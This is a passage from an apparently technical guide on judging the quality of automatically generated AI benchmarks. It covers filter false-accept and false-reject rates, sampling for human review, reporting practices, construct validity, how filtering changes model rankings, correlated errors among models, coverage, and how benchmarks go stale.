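One way to estimate what gets through is to plant defects in scenarios, as is done to test auditors, and run the whole filter on them. In the locked cabinet scenario, for example, the evaluator could delete the note. The results show which kinds of fault the filter misses, but not how common those faults are in the generator's own output.

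A labelled set avoids artificial defects by using scenarios that people have already judged. TASTE's set came from comparing a benchmark with its corrected version. But faults in a human-written benchmark may differ from a generator's, and any broken scenario that the correction missed is labelled sound. Labelling a random sample of the generator's own unfiltered candidates is better. The sample needs about 66 broken scenarios to estimate a false-accept rate of about 22% to within 10 percentage points, and TASTE's set had 17.

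The third way is to review random samples of both the kept and the rejected scenarios by hand. In the funnel above, the filter keeps 533 scenarios and rejects 467. Suppose reviewers find 7 broken scenarios among 100 kept ones and 22 sound scenarios among 100 rejected ones. Scaled to the full sets, that is about 37 broken scenarios kept and 103 sound ones rejected. The filter therefore accepts about 9% of all broken scenarios and rejects about 17% of all sound ones, and neither rate can be calculated from the kept scenarios alone.

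*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how an agent copes when its teammates give wrong or incomplete answers. Its automated checks rejected 296 of 1,296 candidates. For each stage of checking, people judged 100 candidates chosen at random from both those the stage had accepted and those it had rejected. They agreed with the automated verdict in 93% to 100% of cases, and every disagreement involved a candidate that the check had wrongly rejected.

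Despite the 93% figure, nearly half of the program's rejections at the last stage were mistakes, since it rejected 15 of the 100 candidates and people rejected only 8. One of the pipeline's checks requires a model to solve a task three times in a row. A model that solves a sound task 90% of the time would fail this check 27% of the time.

A set of scenarios can contain faults even if a sample from it has none. If a sample of 50 kept scenarios has no faults, the 95% upper bound on the broken share is about 6%, by the same calculation as for repeated failures in trial runs. In a set of 533, that means up to about 31 broken scenarios. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a faultless sample of about 300.

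These bounds assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 50 is consistent with up to about 12% of scenarios being broken. Reviewers should therefore have the instruction, the checker, the reference solution and some recorded runs, and should try to complete the scenario themselves where practical.

When reviewers find a faulty scenario, removing it isn't enough, because the same template or prompt may have produced others like it. After fixing the cause, the evaluator needs a new random sample, since the first one no longer represents the set.

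### What to report

Anyone who uses a generated benchmark needs enough information to judge how many broken scenarios it may contain. A report should state at least the following:

- **How many candidates the generator produced, and how many were left after each stage.** *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, admitted 53 of 156 candidates. Not all the others were defective: it replaced 17 that were too broad with narrower tasks and dropped nine that overlapped with selected ones. It also gives the number of admitted tasks that each check covered.
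- **Why candidates were rejected.** *EComAgentBench* (2026), which tests shopping agents, sorts its 259 rejections out of 921 candidates by their main reason, such as a leak of information that should have stayed hidden. If the filter stops at the first failure, these counts depend on the order of the checks, so the report should give the order too.
- **How many failures came from the infrastructure.** *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on live tool servers. When an overloaded model provider returned empty replies, its pipeline at first counted them as rejections, and only 46% of the specifications appeared valid. Once the pipeline retried those calls, the figure on its largest run was 74%.
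- **Which models wrote, repaired, checked and attempted the scenarios, including their versions.** In VADE, most of the work at every stage ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One copy writes a reference analysis and another has to reproduce it without seeing the conclusions, so the two copies may still share a mistake.
- **What people reviewed.** This includes the size of the sample, how the evaluator chose it, whether it included rejected scenarios, and what the reviewers found.
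- **Which version the results apply to.** Chen and colleagues freeze the question, the reference analysis and the scoring rules together. Any later change creates a new version, and they keep the old one. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a repaired checker.

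## What passing the checks does not guarantee

A scenario that has no defect the earlier checks could find can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the tested system. This can happen even when the scenario loads, a capable system can complete it, the checker gives the right verdict on every run, and the tested system doesn't recognise the test.

### Completing a task through another skill

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the ability or disposition the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

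A sound task can still measure the wrong skill. Many readers take a model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, as a measure of how well it uses a graphical interface. In one task, the agent has to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this by clicking and dragging, but an agent can write a short Python script that edits the file. The resulting spreadsheet is correct, so the checker should pass it, but the run is evidence of programming skill rather than skill with a graphical interface.

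The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all 361 OSWorld tasks and found that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents on the tasks without adding a specialised method for controlling the screen. Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 54.0%, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 49.9%. After an audit, the figures were 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% as ordinary screen-using agents, so a system could get most of the way to a top score with fairly little skill at using a screen.

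One remedy is to restrict the tools and report the restricted results separately. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists systems without coding actions separately. In August 2026, the top system on that list scored 86.0%, compared with 90.2% for the top system overall. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw some models download Python packages even though their setup included no tool for running code. Removing the terminal would prevent this, but it would make the desktop less realistic.

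### Comparing a test with other tests

An evaluator can look for this kind of problem statistically. A test of bias should rank models in much the same order as other tests of bias do (*convergent validity*), and its ranking should be less similar to those from tests of reasoning (*discriminant validity*). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

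One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A higher BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

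The scoring method also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly. Sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than naming the same concept did. Two sets of scenarios from one generator usually share a format and a judge, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either set measures what it should.

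These comparisons need results from many models on many tests, and the other tests may be invalid too. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so a developer can run some of the same models on a new benchmark fairly cheaply. The results can still be hard to interpret, because safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. This could mean that some are bad tests or that the label covers several different things. General ability also raises scores on many tests, which makes different abilities hard to separate.

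In tests of conduct, the simulated environment can also partly create the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent, as *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) points out about simulated markets. For example, if a simulated seller lowers the price after every refusal, almost any agent will look like a tough negotiator. Repeating the test with different simulated sellers would expose this, but it wouldn't show which seller is most realistic.

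### Tasks that the filtering model can't do

A filter that requires a model to succeed also removes sound tasks that are too hard for that model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *OdysseyBench*, a benchmark that tests agents on office work, with the details of each task spread over at least five days of conversation. Their pipeline counted a generated task as valid only if OpenAI's o3 completed it twice, once from the full description and once from a brief statement of the goal with instructions for the subtasks.

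According to the paper, the model's problem-solving ability inherently limits this check. Three annotators therefore reviewed the tasks by hand. They removed poor ones and deliberately included tasks that met the quality standards but that o3 couldn't solve.

Two people later attempted a random sample of the newly written tasks and completed 91.43%. The published percentages are consistent with completing 32 of 35 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. In the benchmark's main test, o3 completed 61.26% of the newly written tasks. If both figures are about right, at least 30% of the newly written tasks are ones that people can complete but o3 did not.

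Human curation works well here because people can do office tasks in a reasonable time. But testing the strongest systems will require tasks that would take a specialist a month or that nobody has ever done. Reviewers can only read such tasks and judge whether they look possible, which is much weaker evidence than a witness.

### How a filter can change the ranking

Filters that require a model to fail have the opposite effect, because they define difficulty by what one model can't do. Suppose system A, a newer version of model M, and system B, from another company, attempt the same 100 sound tasks.

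| Tasks | Number | A completes | B completes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M succeeds | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| M fails | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 60 |

On the full set, A leads B 70% to 60%. If the filter keeps only the tasks that M fails, B leads 50% to 25%. If it keeps only the tasks that M completes, A leads 100% to 67%. The systems are the same in all three cases, and none of the tasks is broken.

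In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of filtering on four sets of language questions. For each of 18 models, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

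The models' ranking depended on which model had filtered the questions. The model that had done the filtering usually fell several places and never rose. Stronger filtering models also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so selecting for difficulty probably selected for ambiguity too. On one of the sets, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Some of the changes in rank were probably due to chance, since the scores after filtering were so close together. The models were small and trained separately for each task, so the effect could be larger or smaller for current agents.

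More recent studies found much more stable rankings. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262. The rankings of 27 models on the full pool and the smaller set had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full pool contains the smaller set. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied the threshold for keeping generated questions, and the order of the models hardly changed.

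*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) ran a better test of whether a filter is unfair to particular models. Its filter drops a question only if all seven models in a pool answer it correctly. The paper selected questions with six of the models, scored the seventh on them, and repeated this with different models left out. The ranking of the left-out models matched their ranking on the full set.

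The way the filter uses its models could explain much of the difference from the 2021 results. When every model in a varied pool answers a question correctly, the question does little to distinguish between them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues on similar grounds that dropping very easy and very hard tasks should have a limited effect on rankings. But a filter based on one model also drops questions that other models would have failed.

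As with difficult red-team attacks, the filter should therefore use several unrelated models that stay out of the final ranking, and drop only the tasks that all of them complete. An evaluator can also run every system on a random sample of the sound tasks that the filter dropped. These measures protect the ranking better than they protect the scores. One model outside the *OpenTWBench* pool scored 72.0% on all the questions and 59.0% on the published ones, so the published score still depends on which models did the filtering.

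### When models share a misreading

Suppose the instruction is to schedule a biweekly meeting, which can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The generator writes a checker that accepts only a meeting every two weeks. A related model solves the task using the same interpretation, and a related judge does not flag the ambiguity. The scenario passes every check, but a system that books two meetings a week will fail, although its interpretation is reasonable.

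Many pipelines use the same model to write and check tasks, so the checker may share the writer's misreading. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Gemini 3 Flash judged the tool sequences, wrote the tasks, and attempted them with hints. The effect of using a different generator or verifier is still unknown, according to the paper. In *OdysseyBench*, GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks and five copies of GPT-4.1 voted on their quality, so all five votes could reflect the same misreading.

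Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models, and more than 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing two weak models with two strong ones may make their remaining mistakes harder to catch.

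In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some of this agreement is chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. A wrong answer key would also make models that agreed on the right answer appear to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions and misconceptions from similar training data as possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and Claude models seemed to share some errors. That comparison used only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

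An evaluator can measure the overlap before choosing models for the pipeline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs up two models' answers to the same questions and calculates

shared-error rate = pairs with the same wrong answer ÷ pairs with at least one wrong answer.

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions and at least one will be wrong on 36%. If half of the joint errors match, the models will give the same wrong answer on 2% of all questions, or about 6% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If the measured share were 40% instead of 6%, the models would be poor checks on each other.

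The remedy is to use models that rarely make the same mistakes as generator, solver and judge, and to have a person solve a sample of the tasks from the instructions alone. However, measuring how often models share mistakes requires questions with known answers, and two models that make different mistakes on exam questions may still misread the same office task. People also miss ambiguities, particularly when they know what the author meant.

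### Gaps and wrong proportions

A set of individually sound scenarios can still be a poor sample of what the system will face. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In a *coverage gap*, the benchmark has few or no items at some level of difficulty, so a model could improve there without its score changing much. In a *measure mismatch*, the benchmark has too many items at some levels and too few at others. Both problems can also occur across subjects, languages or types of user.

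Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks.

Coverage is easier to improve if the evaluator can measure it. *A Matter of TASTE* uses the *type-token ratio*, the number of different runs of consecutive tool names divided by the total number of runs. For example, the sequence "look up, change, look up, change" contains three pairs of neighbouring tools, but only two different pairs, so its ratio for pairs is 2/3. The new tasks' ratio, averaged over runs of two to six tools, was up to 111% higher than that of the corrected τ²-bench. But the ratio measures only the order of the tools, so a set of tasks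 could score well even if every customer wrote fluent English and wanted only one thing.

Good coverage can also make the frequencies less realistic. *TASTE* keeps one sequence from each cluster, so a request that comes up every minute can have the same weight as one that comes up once a year. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

| Type of request | Share of the test | Share of real use | Failure rate |
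| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple question | 1/3 | 95% | 1% |
| Change to a booking | 1/3 | 4% | 10% |
| Several linked changes | 1/3 | 1% | 50% |

The system fails 20.3% of the test. To estimate its failure rate in use, an evaluator can multiply each type's failure rate by its share of real use and add the results, which gives 0.95% + 0.4% + 0.5%, or 1.85%. Reporting 20.3% as the share of customers who would have a problem would therefore be a mistake. Including so many linked changes in the test is still reasonable, because evaluators need enough of them to measure how often the system fails on them.

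This correction requires records of real use, which don't exist before a system's release and which companies rarely publish. It also can't account for requests that the test leaves out. If 2% of real requests fit none of the three types, the failure rate in use could be from about 1.8% to 3.8%. Attacks may have no stable frequency, since an attacker who finds a prompt that works will keep sending it. Converting the failure rate on a set of red-team prompts into a rate of harm therefore requires a separate estimate of how attackers behave.

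### How validity expires

A scenario can become invalid without anyone editing it. About 10% of OSWorld tasks use live data from the internet. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and the checker looks for particular elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's pages. If TripAdvisor changed its page structure, no agent could pass.

Zhu and colleagues recommend stating each tool's exact version in the instructions and freezing the environment when the benchmark is released. But a frozen environment becomes outdated, like the stored records in AeroCopilotBench. An agent that knows only the latest version of a program may fail on a three-year-old version, and that failure may not matter to anyone.

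Repairing the tasks also makes it harder to compare scores over time. A large update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's instructions, and the maintainers have since changed about another 10%. Epoch AI notes that fixing errors that had made tasks too hard can look like progress by the models. Rerunning older systems on the repaired version would separate the effect of the repairs from real progress, but this is possible only while those systems are still available.

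Simulated users are also part of the environment. *A Matter of TASTE* tested agents on its 50 airline tasks with two different models playing the customer:

| Agent | Score with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer | Score with GPT-5.2 as the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 34% |

Changing the simulated customer reversed the ranking of the agents. With only 50 tasks, some of the difference could be chance, but a company that updates the model playing the customer could still change the results. Evaluators can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which they can store and run indefinitely. They can also report results for at least two simulated customers. Neither step shows which simulated customer behaves most like a real one.

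Published scenarios can also enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce a memorized answer, as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can keep some scenarios private and regularly replace the published ones. Generated scenarios are easier to replace, but each new set has to go through the whole filter again and may be easier or harder than the last. Evaluators can measure the change in difficulty by running the same systems on both sets. A developer could still train a model on thousands of scenarios from the same generator, and the model might learn patterns specific to that generator without improving at the real task.

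The results of the checks also may not hold for a better model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studied multiple-choice law questions that a model can answer from the options alone. After the questions that one model could answer this way were removed, a better model could still answer some of the remaining questions without reading them. None of the filter versions tested solved the problem. The paper recommends publishing each model's options-only score next to its normal score, after correcting for any tendency to choose a particular position. For agent scenarios, the equivalent would be to repeat the search for shortcuts with each stronger model.
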